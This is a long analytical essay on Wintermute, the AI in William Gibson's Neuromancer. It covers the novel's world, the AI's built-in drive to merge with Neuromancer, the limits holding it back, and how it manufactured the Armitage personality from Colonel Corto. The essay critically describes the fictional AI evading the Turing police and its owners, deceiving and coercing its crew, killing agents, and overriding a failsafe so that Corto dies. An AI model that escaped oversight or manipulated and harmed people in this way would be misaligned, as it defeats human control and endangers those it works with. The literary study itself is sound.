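# Wintermute in Neuromancer: an AI built to escape its limits by manipulating people

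## The novel, its world and its two AIs

*Neuromancer* (1984), by William Gibson, is a science fiction novel about a hacker who takes part in a burglary for an employer he has never met. The employer turns out to be Wintermute, an artificial intelligence whose makers gave it a need to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer. The law forbids the merger, and Wintermute cannot carry it out alone, so it hires, deceives, threatens and kills people until the merger happens.

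*Neuromancer* was Gibson's first novel. According to its publisher, Orion Books, it is the only novel to have won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards, three of the best-known prizes in science fiction. Gibson wrote two sequels, *Count Zero* (1986) and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988). Critics usually treat *Neuromancer* as the central work of cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that sets advanced technology among crime and urban decay. In the study guide *William Gibson*, Brians ranks it as the first cyberpunk novel and still the best, but he finds its plot and characters shallow and thinks its value lies in how Gibson tells the story. Anyone who reads the book for its picture of an AI is therefore relying on a plot that some of its admirers consider weak.

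### The world of the story

The novel is set some decades after 1984, following a three-week war that left the centre of Bonn radioactive. Large corporations dominate ordinary life. They house their employees, and one of them implants microprocessors in its senior staff to monitor their blood. A black market in drugs, organs, surgery and stolen data operates beneath them. One of its centres is Night City, a district of Chiba in Japan. The hacker, Case, suspects that Night City survives because new technology needs an unsupervised place to develop.

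People in this underworld sell a single skill, job by job, and ask few questions about the client. Molly, the fighter who recruits Case, admits in chapter 2 that she does not know "who or what" they are working for, even after a couple of months on the payroll. Information also serves as money. The surgeons who repair Case's nerves are paid with the program that tells them how to do it. This market suits Wintermute well, because it has no body and its only legal standing is a limited form of Swiss citizenship, but it has plenty of information.

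Much of the action happens in cyberspace, which the characters also call the matrix. A children's programme in chapter 3 defines it as "a consensual hallucination experienced daily by billions of legitimate operators". It is a shared, visible representation of the data in the world's computers. A hacker straps electrodes to his forehead, connects them to a portable machine (a "deck") and sees banks and companies as coloured shapes on an endless grid. Security programs called ICE guard the data inside the shapes, and the strongest can kill an intruder through his nerves. A program that breaks through ICE is called an icebreaker. Also important to the plot are simstim, which lets one person feel what another person's senses are taking in, and constructs, which are recorded or artificially built personalities that run on machines.

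AIs in this world are rare and closely policed. An international agency, the Turing police, registers them and destroys any that try to become more intelligent. Case explains in chapter 7 that some are hardly brighter than dogs and that the smart ones are only as smart as the agency allows. Wintermute's computer is in Berne and Neuromancer's is in Rio de Janeiro. Both belong to Tessier-Ashpool, a family company whose members spend long periods frozen. The family's home, the Villa Straylight, occupies one tip of Freeside, a spindle-shaped resort in orbit.

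### The characters

| Character | Role |
|---|---|
| Case | A hacker of twenty-four, through whose eyes the reader sees nearly everything |
| Molly | A hired fighter with mirrored lenses over her eyes and blades under her fingernails |
| Armitage | The crew's commander, a personality that Wintermute built over a broken soldier, Colonel Willis Corto |
| Peter Riviera | An addict and sadist whose implants let him project holograms |
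| The Dixie Flatline | A construct of McCoy Pauley, the dead hacker who trained Case |
| The Finn | A New York dealer in stolen software and an old contact of Molly's |
| Julius Deane | A smuggler and informant in Chiba, 135 years old |
| Linda Lee | Case's former girlfriend in Chiba |
| 3Jane | A daughter of the Tessier-Ashpool family, who knows the password that frees the AIs |
| The Zion colonists | Rastafarians in an orbital settlement, who supply a tug and its pilot, Maelcum |
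| Wintermute | The AI that plans the burglary in order to bring about the merger |
| Neuromancer | The second AI, which can preserve the personalities of the dead and which resists the merger |

### The story

Case was one of the best hackers in the Sprawl, the continuous city between Boston and Atlanta, until he stole from his employers. They damaged his nervous system with a wartime Russian toxin, and he can no longer enter cyberspace. When the novel opens, he is dealing on the streets of Chiba so recklessly that he seems to want someone to kill him. Molly brings him to Armitage, who offers to have the damage repaired in exchange for his work, and the surgery succeeds. Before the crew leaves Japan, someone kills Linda Lee for computer memory she stole from Case. In chapter 3, Armitage reveals that the surgeons also put fifteen sacs of the same toxin into Case's arteries. The sacs are slowly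 dissolving, and Armitage will have them made harmless only if Case finishes the job.

The first task is to steal the Dixie Flatline from the vault of Sense/Net, a media company. A street gang covers the theft with a hoax about a poison attack, and fourteen bystanders die as a result. Meanwhile, Case and Molly investigate on their own and learn in chapter 5 that Wintermute is behind Armitage. In chapter 6, Case finds the file on Corto, the survivor of a wartime mission that his superiors had expected to fail.

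In Istanbul the crew abducts Riviera and forces him to work for them. Wintermute also contacts Case directly for the first time there, by calling a hotel pay phone. Case hangs up on the voice, and every other phone in the row rings once as he walks past. The crew goes on to Zion, where the elders report that a voice on the radio has already asked them to help. Near Freeside, in chapter 9, Case approaches Wintermute in cyberspace. Wintermute stops his brain activity for about forty seconds and uses the time to talk to him, appearing as Julius Deane. The crew then receives a Chinese military icebreaker strong enough to cut into an AI's defences. In chapter 13, three Turing agents arrest Case for conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence, and Wintermute kills them with a pilotless aircraft and a gardening robot.

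The break-in that follows, the Straylight run, has two halves that must finish together. Case and the Flatline steer the icebreaker through the company's ICE. Molly has to get through the villa to 3Jane and bring her to a terminal shaped like a jewelled head, where someone must speak the password. Wintermute's makers built it so that it cannot know the password.

The plan soon goes wrong. In chapter 16 Armitage relapses into Corto, believes he is back in the war, and dies when he launches an escape craft whose hatch Wintermute has jammed open. Riviera, sent ahead to charm 3Jane, changes sides, and Molly is captured. Case and Maelcum go into the villa after her. On the way, Neuromancer traps Case on a simulated beach with a living likeness of Linda Lee and urges him to stay, but he refuses. 3Jane then tires of Riviera, who flees, already dying from poison Molly put in his drugs. In chapter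 23 Molly and Case pressure 3Jane into speaking the password as the icebreaker gets through, and the two AIs become one mind.

In the coda, Case is free of the toxin and has his pay, and Molly has left him. The merged mind visits him to say that it now extends through the whole matrix and has found signs of another mind like itself in old radio transmissions from Alpha Centauri. Later, during an ordinary job, Case glimpses three figures far off in cyberspace: Neuromancer, Linda Lee and a copy of himself.

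### Goals, and ways of moving people

Describing what Wintermute does to the crew requires a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. A grandmother's final goal might be to see her grandchildren. She also wants a train ticket, but she will forget about it if her son offers to drive her. A person who is useful to someone else's plan can be dropped in the same way. He may be well cared for while the plan needs him, as Case is when he receives a new pancreas and an expensive deck, but this care doesn't show that anyone values him for himself.

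Manipulation is influence that steers a person by bypassing their judgement, often without their noticing. A teenager manipulates her father if she asks for the car keys while he is on the telephone, knowing that he will nod at anything, even though she has not lied or threatened him. Coercion is influence by an open threat that leaves the person no acceptable alternative. A landlord coerces a tenant with nowhere else to go by telling her to withdraw her complaint or be out by Friday. She still uses her judgement, and decides to give in. Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false, either by lying or by arranging what they see, as a seller does by winding back a car's mileage counter.

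The categories overlap, since a lie is often the easiest way round someone's judgement, but they are different wrongs, and some are easier to detect than others. Case knows about the toxin sacs because a threat works only if the person threatened knows about it. Manipulation is much harder to establish, even for its target. Lying awake in chapter 10, Case wonders whether Wintermute had Deane order Linda Lee's death, and asks himself, "How subtle a form could manipulation take?" Wintermute denies it in the next chapter, but Case has no other evidence at that point.

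### The question and the evidence

Wintermute, which Gibson created in 1984, can be read as an early portrait of a machine that pursues a built-in goal and manipulates people to get around its built-in limits. That reading fits the plot summary, but some of what Wintermute does looks more like blackmail, or like plain employment, since it pays the survivors and Case knows from chapter 5 onwards that an AI is behind the job. The Dixie Flatline also warns Case in chapter 10 that nobody can understand an AI's motives, because an AI is not human. If the Flatline is right, even the words "goal" and "manipulation" may be too strong.

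The novel is the first source of evidence about Wintermute, but it is a weak one in one respect. The narration stays close to Case, so much of what the reader learns about Wintermute's purposes comes from Wintermute itself, talking to a man whose help it needs. Its actions are often a safer guide to those purposes than what it tells him.

This report cites the novel by chapter because page numbers differ between editions. The first edition has 271 pages, SuperSummary's *Neuromancer* guide gives 320, and Open Library lists 63 editions. Taciuch arranges his teaching notes in *Neuromancer Notes* by the novel's four titled parts, which are too long for locating a passage. Brians goes chapter by chapter and counts the coda as chapter 24. His guide is useful for finding passages but has at least one error. He writes in his note on chapter 18 that Molly kills 3Jane's bodyguard, Hideo, but in his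 note on chapter 22 Hideo is still fighting.

Other evidence comes from outside the book. Gibson's interviews and earlier fictional machines help show what he intended and what he inherited, although a writer can create a likeness without intending one. Literary critics and philosophers have proposed readings of Wintermute that compete with this one. Theories of goals and manipulation provide tests for whether Wintermute can be said to have goals or to manipulate people at all. Experiments and incidents involving real AI systems can show whether any of them behave comparably, but not what the novel means.

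## What Wintermute is built to want and what holds it back

Marie-France Tessier, who co-founded Tessier-Ashpool and commissioned both AIs, died decades before the novel opens. Her plan drives the plot, though nobody living fully understands it. Gibson introduces her late and in pieces, mostly through her daughter 3Jane, who describes the plan in chapter 19.

### The founder's plan

According to 3Jane, her mother, Marie-France, imagined the family living in symbiosis with its AIs. The AIs would make the company's decisions, or at least, as 3Jane corrects herself, the conscious ones. Tessier-Ashpool would become immortal, "a hive, each of us units of a larger entity". A chapter earlier, 3Jane explains why this appealed to her mother, who dreamed of a life with very little individual consciousness. Marie-France considered the evolution of the forebrain a sidestep. With the AIs doing most of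 the family's thinking, she expected members of the clan to suffer the painful side of self-awareness only now and then.

Her husband, Ashpool, could not accept this and strangled her. In chapter 5 the Finn has heard that she died in "some lab accident", presumably the company's story, but Wintermute and Neuromancer both later confirm that Ashpool killed her. Neuromancer adds that she died before it could "read the book of her days". She apparently meant Neuromancer to record her personality, as it later records Linda Lee's. After her death, 3Jane says, the family lost all direction and began to burrow into itself.

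3Jane is an honest witness, but her knowledge of Wintermute's origins is second-hand. Ashpool killed her mother before he last went into the freezer, and 3Jane was born, or "decanted", after that, so she cannot have known her mother. She relies on nearly a thousand hours of her mother's recordings and on the cores, the company's central computers. As a child she heard voices in the cores and took them for ghosts. One of them was Wintermute, so some of what the reader learns about its origins comes from a person it has been talking to since she was small. She admits that she never really understood her mother, who could be "extremely secretive", and she only suspects that the AIs' present behaviour grew out of "certain capacities" that her mother ordered for the original software.

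In the coda, Case concludes that Marie-France must have built into Wintermute the compulsion to free itself and unite with Neuromancer. This is the book's plainest statement of where the drive comes from, but it is an inference by Case, who overheard 3Jane through Molly's ears. Wintermute lent it some support before the run, when it told Molly that it could have got out long ago if the family had become what they wanted to be. That remark makes most sense if the AI's release was part of the hive Marie-France had in mind, or would have followed from it.

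### A compulsion it cannot explain

Wintermute gives its fullest account of its own motive in chapter 17. Armitage is dead, and Case asks who will tell him how to get rid of the toxin sacs, and who will get Molly out, if Wintermute stops existing when the run succeeds. Wintermute, appearing as the Finn, compares itself to salmon, which are compelled to swim upstream. "Well, I'm under compulsion myself," it says. "And I don't know why." It says its speculations about the reason would take a couple of Case's lifetimes to hear, but it knows only that it will become part of something much bigger.

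Three chapters earlier, Wintermute told Case that it would cease after the run. Now it assures him that the parts of it that exist will still be there, and that he will get his "payoff". It offers this second version just when Case is worrying about the toxin and about Molly, which is a good reason to distrust it. The confession of ignorance is more credible because Wintermute gains little by it, since an accomplice who is losing his nerve would surely prefer to hear a reason. Wintermute also said much the same in chapter 14, before Case had asked for any such assurance, when it said that it had no idea why it was there.

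The compulsion gives Wintermute a goal but doesn't dictate how to reach it. In chapter 9, Wintermute tells Case that planning is not its "basic mode" and that it improvises, preferring situations to plans. So the merger is its final goal, and escaping its limits is a means to it. Readers sometimes treat the escape as the goal. Taciuch, in *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, writes that Wintermute wants to transcend its hardwired limits and "to become", although he adds that its motives will never be clear to us. The salmon speech suggests something less like ambition, since a salmon passes a weir only because it is on the way.

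### The law and the owner

Six obstacles hold Wintermute back in different ways. The most visible is the law, enforced by the Turing police, whose registry lists "Wintermute" as the recognition code for the Berne machine. Brians traces the agency's name to Alan Turing, the pioneer of machine intelligence who suggested that a computer might become indistinguishable from a human being. International treaties give the agency a great deal of freedom to act. One of the agents who arrest Case in chapter 13 says they are at home with "situations of legal ambiguity", and another tells him to come and testify at the AI's trial or die on the spot.

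This legal limit works only if somebody notices a violation. The agents found Wintermute's trail because of the operation on Case's nerves. The owner of the illegal clinic that performed it applied for seven basic patents on the process and ended up with a controlling interest in three major medical research consortiums, which was unusual enough for a back-street clinic to attract the agency's interest. The law cannot physically stop Wintermute from hiring a surgeon or bribing a policeman, but it makes every conspicuous act risky. This is one reason Wintermute works through people who do not know whom they work for.

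Ownership restrains Wintermute only weakly. Tessier-Ashpool owns its mainframe and basic software, but Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship. The Flatline finds this very funny and compares it to owning Case's brain and everything Case knew, when "your thoughts have Swiss citizenship". In practice, most of the owners are asleep in freezers, and Wintermute uses their property. The Chinese icebreaker that will cut into Tessier-Ashpool's computers reaches Case in chapter 10 from one of the company's own subsidiaries, Bockris Systems of Frankfurt. Case traces Bockris to a parent company in Berne and, three steps further up, to Tessier-Ashpool.

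Wintermute and the other AI still generate the ICE around the company's core data, so Wintermute is hiring burglars to break through defenses it helps maintain. Gibson never explains why it cannot simply lower them. Presumably it was built to maintain them, just as it was built with the compulsion to escape its limits.

The owners still have one real safeguard because the cores report to the family. They wake Ashpool about twenty hours before Molly stumbles on him in chapter 15 and tell him that "our intelligences are mad". He promises to deal with the matter, but when she arrives he is drunk, drugged and killing himself.

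### Shackles and a shotgun

The best-known account of the AIs' limits comes from the Flatline, in the same conversation in chapter 10. Case cannot see why an AI would pay people to attack it. The Flatline guesses that the job is to cut "the hard-wired shackles that keep this baby from getting any smarter". An AI can work hard and earn itself time "to write cookbooks or whatever", he explains, but the Turing police will wipe it as soon as it starts working out how to make itself smarter. "Every AI ever built," he says, "has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead."

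He is describing two devices. The shackles are part of the machine and prevent growth whether or not anyone is watching. The shotgun destroys an AI that somebody has caught trying to grow. Wintermute cannot remove the shackles itself and could be destroyed if anyone saw it try, so it needs an outsider who has neither problem, such as a man with a portable deck and a military virus.

The Flatline is only a partly reliable source for this. He has more experience than most, because the Tessier-Ashpool AI in Rio stopped his brain when he tried to break into it. But he is a recording of a hacker, he offers the shackles as "my guess", and he gives no sign of having seen one of the electromagnetic shotguns he describes. Later chapters confirm his guess about the shackles. Case learns in chapter 14 that the run is supposed to "scramble the cores", and soon afterwards he tells the Flatline that the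 guess was right and that the hardwiring has a manual override.

The shotgun is more doubtful. The Turing agents never mention it when they arrest Case. They have good evidence of a conspiracy, so if they could destroy Wintermute at once, it is hard to see why they would go to Freeside for a burglar and talk about a trial. The weapon may exist but require a court's permission, or the phrase may be the Flatline's way of describing the agency's power to wipe a machine. Steve Ranger, in ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws*, doubts that such policing would work on real systems, because they do not run on a single computer. Even in the novel, it is unclear what the shotgun would have to destroy. Wintermute tells Case in chapter 9 that he is wrong to confuse the mainframe in Berne with the entity he is talking to, and 3Jane calls that entity "a sort of subprogram".

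### A missing self and a missing word

In the same scene Wintermute compares itself to a man with severed lobes and tells Case he is dealing with a small part of the left brain. It has little personality, if any, and says in chapter 18 that it needs borrowed ones to talk to people at all. This slows it down. It warns Case that if he shoots the figure of Julius Deane, it will need several hours of his subjective time to produce another spokesman. According to Taciuch, Wintermute is the intellect and Neuromancer the personality, and Wintermute has no self until they join. If so, the missing self differs from the other limits because the merger would fix it, while the others block the merger.

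The password is the strangest of the restraints. Wintermute explains it in chapter 14, in front of the jewelled head where someone will have to speak the word. It can search Case's memory and follow every object in the villa, but it says it could not know the word even if Case knew it and told it. "I am that which knoweth not the word," it says. Anyone who learns an ordinary password can use it, but Wintermute's designer made it unable to know this one, so greater intelligence or patience would make no difference. The merger therefore cannot happen unless a human being speaks the word. Wintermute has to work through other people to make that happen, and the crew eventually gets the word out of 3Jane.

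### Doors, keys and antiques

Wintermute can control anything connected to a network it can reach. In chapter 11, it opens a magnetic lock for Case in a Freeside brothel where Molly is hiding, because the locks there belong to Freeside's security system. The Villa Straylight is harder for it to get through because the family has filled the place with antiques, including a carved teak door with a simple mechanical lock that has no wiring. In chapter 15, Case watches Molly pick the lock and realises that Wintermute would need a drone or a human agent to get past it.

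An old Chubb key lies in a drawer behind the door. Wintermute saw somebody lose it twenty years earlier, when it could do little more than watch through the villa's security and custodial systems. It got a boy to leave the key in the drawer, killed him to keep the place secret, and waited. It complained to Molly that the family was always frustrating it with "all their nineteenth-century stuff". The locks were chosen for taste rather than to contain an AI, but they have delayed Wintermute for longer than the Turing police have.

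Some barriers inside the villa are software, but they have the same effect. Wintermute can keep the alarms from going off, yet the Flatline reports in chapter 16 that it could not override the basic gate program to let Molly in. Riviera had to persuade 3Jane, who had been tampering with the entrances for years, to do it.

The Straylight run deals with these limits by different routes, and it leaves the law almost untouched.

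| Limit | How it holds Wintermute back | What the run is meant to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The law | The Turing police register AIs and destroy any that try to become smarter | Nothing directly; Wintermute kills the agents to gain time, and the merged mind later alters the Turing records |
| Ownership | The company owns the machine and software, and its cores can alert the family | The icebreaker cuts into the cores while most of the family is frozen |
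| Hardware | Built-in shackles cap its intelligence and keep it apart from Neuromancer | The icebreaker reaches the cores just as someone speaks the password |
| No stable personality | It must borrow other people's in order to talk | The merger joins it to Neuromancer, which has one |
| The password | It cannot hold the word, even if someone tells it | Molly gets the word from 3Jane, for someone to speak at the terminal |
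| Physical barriers | It cannot work mechanical locks or the villa's gate | Riviera persuades 3Jane to open the gate; Molly picks the lock and carries the key |

### Who set the limits

Marie-France wanted her AIs to do great things, and she seems to have given one of them a need to join the other. Yet the company ended up with two machines that could not join. Readers have offered two main explanations for this.

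Taciuch's explanation is that Marie-France planned the symbiosis, but "apparently" the Turing police would not allow it, and the two AIs were cut off. The Flatline's claim that every AI has the same kind of restraint fits this well. Ashpool's memory may fit it too. He recalls paying billions for the AIs when they were "rather a racy concept", so the rules could have tightened after he and his wife placed the order. The password is harder to explain, because an agency that wanted to keep two AIs apart for good would have no reason to provide a word that unites them, and even less reason to leave it with the family that owns them.

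The other explanation is that the builders deliberately divided the AIs to get them past the police. The review site MostlyFiction takes this view in passing, and *Something Bigger*, an undated student essay, develops it into a theory. In the essay's account, Wintermute has a drive but does not know its purpose, while Neuromancer understands itself but has no wish to grow. These apparent defects are camouflage, because neither AI is, strictly speaking, trying to make itself smarter, and so neither sets off the shotgun. Together, they amount to one mind that can improve without limit.

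This is ingenious, and it gives a reason for Wintermute's ignorance, which is otherwise hard to explain. But it assumes that the Turing police test for intentions. The agents in chapter 13 show no interest in whether Wintermute understands its own motives, and they act because they see somebody about to augment an AI. *Something Bigger* also suggests that Marie-France set the merger as a kind of training, so that Wintermute would spend years learning to manipulate people. That is hard to reconcile with her plan as 3Jane describes it, in which her family would be a willing part of the hive. If she had lived and persuaded them, Wintermute would have had nobody to manipulate.

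The password is probably the best clue. 3Jane learned it as a child, but she isn't sure whether it came from a dream or from the diaries of her mother, Marie-France. If it was in the diaries, Marie-France knew the word and may well have chosen it. She could then have complied with the law outwardly, with two capped machines in two countries, while keeping the means of joining them at home until the family was ready. Ashpool's crime would have cut that plan short. Wintermute, in Berne, still needed to merge, but the password had passed to 3Jane, who had no reason to use it.

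On that reading, the law required the cap, the founder provided the password, and the family's taste in furniture accounts for the remaining limits. This is the simplest explanation of the evidence, but Gibson confirms none of it. He does not establish whether the Turing police existed when the AIs were built.

### Whose wishes Wintermute serves

Wintermute defies the law and works against the living members of the family. It gave 3Jane what it calls "the odd hint" about tampering with her father's freezer, which pushed him into suicide. By the time Molly meets her, 3Jane has ambitions for the company, and Riviera says a pair of insane AIs would only get in the way. 3Jane is inclined to keep the password to herself.

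Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI is rebelling or a company is breaking the law. In chapter 5, Case first assumes that AIs have no autonomy, so the parent corporation must be behind Armitage. The Turing agent Michèle instead blames the AI, accusing Case of helping "this thing to free itself and grow". The Flatline sees no way to distinguish a move by the company from a move by its AI. If Case's conclusion in the coda is right, the two are less distinct than any of them supposes, because the AI's move began as an instruction from one of the company's founders.

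In that sense Wintermute resembles an executor who carries out a dead woman's will over her heirs' objections. He may break the law and make enemies of the whole family, but he is loyal to her. The comparison fails because Wintermute achieves the goal Marie-France gave it without serving her purpose. She wanted the AIs to take her family into a shared, immortal life. When they merge, Ashpool is dead, 3Jane has spoken the word under pressure, and the new mind includes none of the family and has no evident use for them. If Wintermute was telling Case the truth about the salmon, it could hardly have done otherwise, since an agent that does not know why it was given a goal cannot notice when the reason no longer holds.

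## How Wintermute turned Colonel Corto into Armitage

Wintermute needed a person to hire the rest of its crew. It found Willis Corto, a former colonel in the American Special Forces, in a psychiatric institution near Toulon, in the south of France. In chapter 9, Wintermute tells Case that Corto was the first member of the crew and "very nearly didn't make it". Corto has become Armitage by the time Case meets him in Chiba.

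### Screaming Fist

Operation Screaming Fist was an attempt to cripple a Russian computer centre at Kirensk in Siberia with a virus during the three-week war. Corto's team trained for three years. They flew in microlights, tiny aircraft that had no guns because each had to carry a hacker, a prototype deck and the virus. Shuttles opened a gap in the Russian defences with pulse bombs, and the planes dropped through it at night. The hackers had broken through the ICE and were ready to release the virus when the Russians fired electromagnetic pulse weapons, which wiped the planes' flight circuits. The Russians then fired lasers, and Corto's plane fell with the hacker dead beside him.

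Corto's own commanders had known about the pulse weapons. Deane tells Case in chapter 2 that they wanted to test new technology and sent the men in anyway, "just to see". Brians wrongly states in his study guide that the Russians had advance warning of the raid and caught Armitage. In the novel, Corto escaped to Finland in a stolen Russian gunship, but its crew had no entry codes, and Finnish reservists shot it to pieces with an antique cannon as it landed. Paramedics sawed him out of the wreck. He had lost his sight, his legs and most of his jaw.

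### The witness

Eleven months later, a congressional aide found Corto in a military hospital in Utah and asked him to testify about the operation. The aide offered him new eyes, new legs and extensive cosmetic surgery. Corto said he preferred to testify as he was, but the aide refused because the hearings were televised. So he appeared "repaired, refurnished, and extensively rehearsed", and told a moving story that a group in Congress had largely invented to protect parts of the Pentagon. He gradually understood that his testimony had saved the careers of three officers who had suppressed reports about the weapons at Kirensk. Once his testimony was no longer needed, the aide told him in a Washington restaurant that it would be dangerous to talk to the wrong people. Corto crushed the man's larynx with one hand and walked out.

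After that he drifted from one violent job to the next. He paid scientists to leave their companies, but he grew obsessed with betrayal and came to loathe the people he recruited. In Singapore he beat a Russian engineer to death. He oversaw a heroin factory in Thailand, worked for a gambling cartel in California, killed for money in Bonn and robbed a bank in Wichita. Then everything went grey, he said in what sounds like a drugged interrogation. Doctors in Paris diagnosed a man without papers as schizophrenic. He became catatonic, and they sent him to Toulon.

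Nearly all of this comes from the file that Case opens in chapter 6, which Wintermute later admits it assembled. Some of the story has other support, since Deane remembers the raid and the gunship, Molly has looked up the operation and found no Armitage in it, and Corto's ravings in chapter 16 are consistent with it. The scenes with the aide are less certain, because he was the only other person present and was dead by the end of them. Wintermute may have embellished them, or Case may have, since he had been drinking all evening and the file was full of gaps.

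It is also odd that Case could read the file so easily. Molly bought the access codes from the Panther Moderns, the street gang that helped with the Sense/Net theft, and the Flatline found no ICE around the data. SuperSummary's *Part 3, Chapters 8-12 Summary* takes the file as Wintermute's warning to Case that Armitage was unstable. That fits chapter 9, where Wintermute mentions the file and a few sentences later predicts Armitage's collapse. In chapter 10, Case suspects that Wintermute is courting him so that he will turn on Armitage. Both could be true, since the crew would need someone else to follow once Armitage collapsed.

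### A cure in Toulon

The experiment at Toulon tried to reverse schizophrenia using computer models. The staff gave randomly chosen patients microcomputers and had students help them write programs. According to the file, Corto was the only success. Wintermute confirms that it reached him through his microcomputer. Corto could do little more than eat, excrete and masturbate, but his "underlying structure of obsessions" was still there, and Wintermute built on his fixation with the raid, the betrayal and the hearings.

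Gibson never shows the process. Case imagines messages streaming across a small screen in a dark ward, and a second personality slowly forming from them. He thinks Wintermute convinced Corto that Armitage was the real man, and that Armitage's memories matched Corto's only up to a point, probably leaving out the betrayal. This is a guess, but Armitage's behaviour supports it. When Case remarks in chapter 2 that nobody got out of Screaming Fist, Armitage tenses and answers that one unit made it back to Helsinki. He insists that he was there, but doesn't mention the officers who sent him or the hearings afterwards.

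Wintermute also needed a way to give Armitage orders. According to LitCharts' *Chapter 16*, the Flatline explains in a message that the AI had been appearing to Armitage as General Girling, who trained Corto for the raid. A soldier would probably obey such a man without many questions. But Taciuch, in *Neuromancer Part 4*, describes Girling as Corto's betrayer as well as his commander. If so, Wintermute kept Armitage obedient by using the face most likely to remind him of what he had to forget.

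Wintermute communicated with Corto through a microcomputer that was part of the hospital's equipment. *Something Bigger* describes Armitage as a husk fitted with cybernetic models and microcomputers, as if Wintermute had put machinery into him, but the novel mentions nothing of the kind. Wang (2006), in *The Power of Knowledge*, is closer when he writes that Wintermute steers people with nothing more than a flow of information. Corto is still an extreme case of manipulation, because in Toulon he had hardly any judgement left to get round, and Wintermute supplied new judgement in its place.

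### What Armitage could do

Wintermute can speak to people without a human agent, but they do not always listen. Case hangs up when it telephones him in Istanbul. The elders of Zion agree to help the voice on their radio, but they suspect from the start that it is a false prophet, and in chapter 16 they tell their pilots to leave. Armitage persuades people more easily because he looks like a former officer with money, a kind of person Case's world already understands.

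Armitage can take a hotel suite, come to terms with the Yakuza and hand cash to the Panther Moderns. He buys Case's equipment, supplies the passports and hires a Turkish secret policeman to trap Riviera. On a trip to Macau he crosses into mainland China, a visit that Case later connects with the Chinese icebreaker. He personally delivers the threat about the poison in Case's arteries, and in Freeside he briefs the crew and decides when Riviera gets his drugs. Molly notices that he has become rich and keeps getting richer, and Case eventually works out that he has been trading Wintermute's information for capital.

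Armitage also helps keep Wintermute hidden. Lupus Yonderboy, who leads the Moderns, calls Armitage "Mr. Who" and tells him that he pays to stay anonymous. Molly has to buy the name of Armitage's employer from the Moderns because he will not tell her.

Wang describes Armitage as Wintermute's personal puppet and its presence in the physical world. His errands fit that description, but Wintermute does not control his body. It has to persuade him, leave him to carry out his orders and hope that he stays sane. By chapter 9 it tells Case that it can no longer keep him stable.

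### Staring at the wall

At their first meeting, Armitage suddenly looks to Case like a statue, inert and enormously heavy. His handsome face resembles a blend of the past decade's media stars. He prefers big hotels near airports. Molly, who has worked with him longest, tells Case in chapter 7 that Armitage has no private life she can find. She says he "sits and stares at the wall" until something clicks and he goes to work for Wintermute. When Case tells her about the file, she concludes that Wintermute built Armitage "from go".

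Case compares Armitage with Wage, a dealer he knew in Chiba. Men at that level hide their personalities, but Wage had vices and lovers, and people said he had children. Armitage has no personality to hide, and his smile means as little to Case as the twitch of an insect's antenna.

In chapter 17, Case explains why Armitage's lack of feeling had not alarmed him sooner. He had always supposed that powerful people gradually turned themselves into parts of the organisations they served, so he had seen it as a mark of rank.

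Armitage shows a few signs of strain before the end. In chapter 11, after Riviera's cabaret, he sits staring at the empty stage and snaps the stem of his wine glass. Case looks into his eyes and sees "nothing there at all". In chapter 14, Wintermute warns Case that Armitage is starting to break down.

### The colonel returns

In chapter 9, Wintermute predicts that Armitage will stay stable for another day or so. The Turing police then arrest both Armitage and Case, but Armitage is soon free, presumably because Wintermute has killed his captors as well as Case's. In chapter 16, he calls Case from the yacht *Haniwa* and asks what Wintermute looks like when Case sees it, and whether it ever looks like General Girling. Then the screen goes blank. The question suggests that Armitage had taken Wintermute for his general and was beginning to doubt it.

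They next hear from Corto, who has blood on his shirt and orders Maelcum to set course for Finland. He weeps, asks Case for damage reports on a unit called Omaha Thunder, and says that Girling has betrayed them. He adds that Case may know Girling by a code name, apparently meaning Wintermute. Corto is wrong about the place and the year, but he has noticed that somebody is using him again.

Case plays along, calling Corto "Colonel" and asking him to open the yacht's lock so they can escape together. He wants to learn how to neutralise the poison before Corto is beyond reach. When Case and Maelcum get aboard, they find that Corto has garrotted the pilot and drilled through the computer with a laser. He has locked himself in the bridge, which doubles as a lifeboat, and started the countdown. Over the radio he tells Case that one of them has to get out and testify, and that he will tell "all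 of it", finally giving the testimony that the aide prevented.

### Who opened the hatch

Corto launches the lifeboat with its hatch open, and the escaping air pulls him into space. Brians blames Corto, saying he sets the lifeboat to separate without closing its seals. A study question on the next chapter, about who is "ultimately behind" the death, hints that someone else is responsible. Taciuch divides the responsibility, writing that Corto launches the lifeboat and Wintermute overrides the safety lock.

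The novel supports Taciuch. Before the launch, the yacht displays a warning that the seals are not intact, and Case shouts to Corto that "they've left your hatch open". Corto only tells him to remember his training. Afterwards Maelcum infers that Wintermute must have overridden the failsafe that should have prevented the ejection. In chapter 17, Case accuses Wintermute and it confesses: "Corto. Yeah. Armitage was already gone. Hadda do it." Wintermute is unreliable, but it had little to gain by admitting this to Case, whose help it still needed. It is unclear whether Wintermute opened the hatch or merely left it open.

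As the countdown runs out, Corto hears the radio fill with static, scraps of Russian and a young man's voice reporting that Omaha Thunder is down. The narration calls this "Wintermute's rendition of the final minute of Screaming Fist". Wintermute was reinforcing the delusion that Case had just been trying to talk Corto out of. Neither guide mentions what Corto hears.

### Rescue or use

One could argue in Wintermute's defence that Corto would probably have stayed catatonic without it, since none of the other patients in the Toulon experiment recovered. Wintermute also did not send him to Siberia or write his testimony. Case comes close to this defence in chapter 17, when he reflects that history had already done "the really messy work" before Wintermute arrived. He compares Corto to a length of wire that breaks after being twisted one way and then the other.

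This defence is weak because Wintermute replaced Corto with somebody else rather than bringing him back, and kept his obsessions because they were useful. Case wonders where Corto had been during those years, and the answer that follows is that he was still falling, burned and blinded, out of the Siberian sky. If that is right, the cure did nothing for Corto. He was in no condition to agree to it, and Armitage could not meaningfully agree either if he did not know what Wintermute had made him from.

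Wintermute used Corto much as the congressional aide had. The aide found him helpless in a hospital, had him repaired to appear on television and gave him a script. Wintermute later found him helpless in another hospital and repaired him for a burglary, but gave him a whole personality rather than a script. The state's guilt is therefore a poor excuse for Wintermute, which used him the same way, only more thoroughly.

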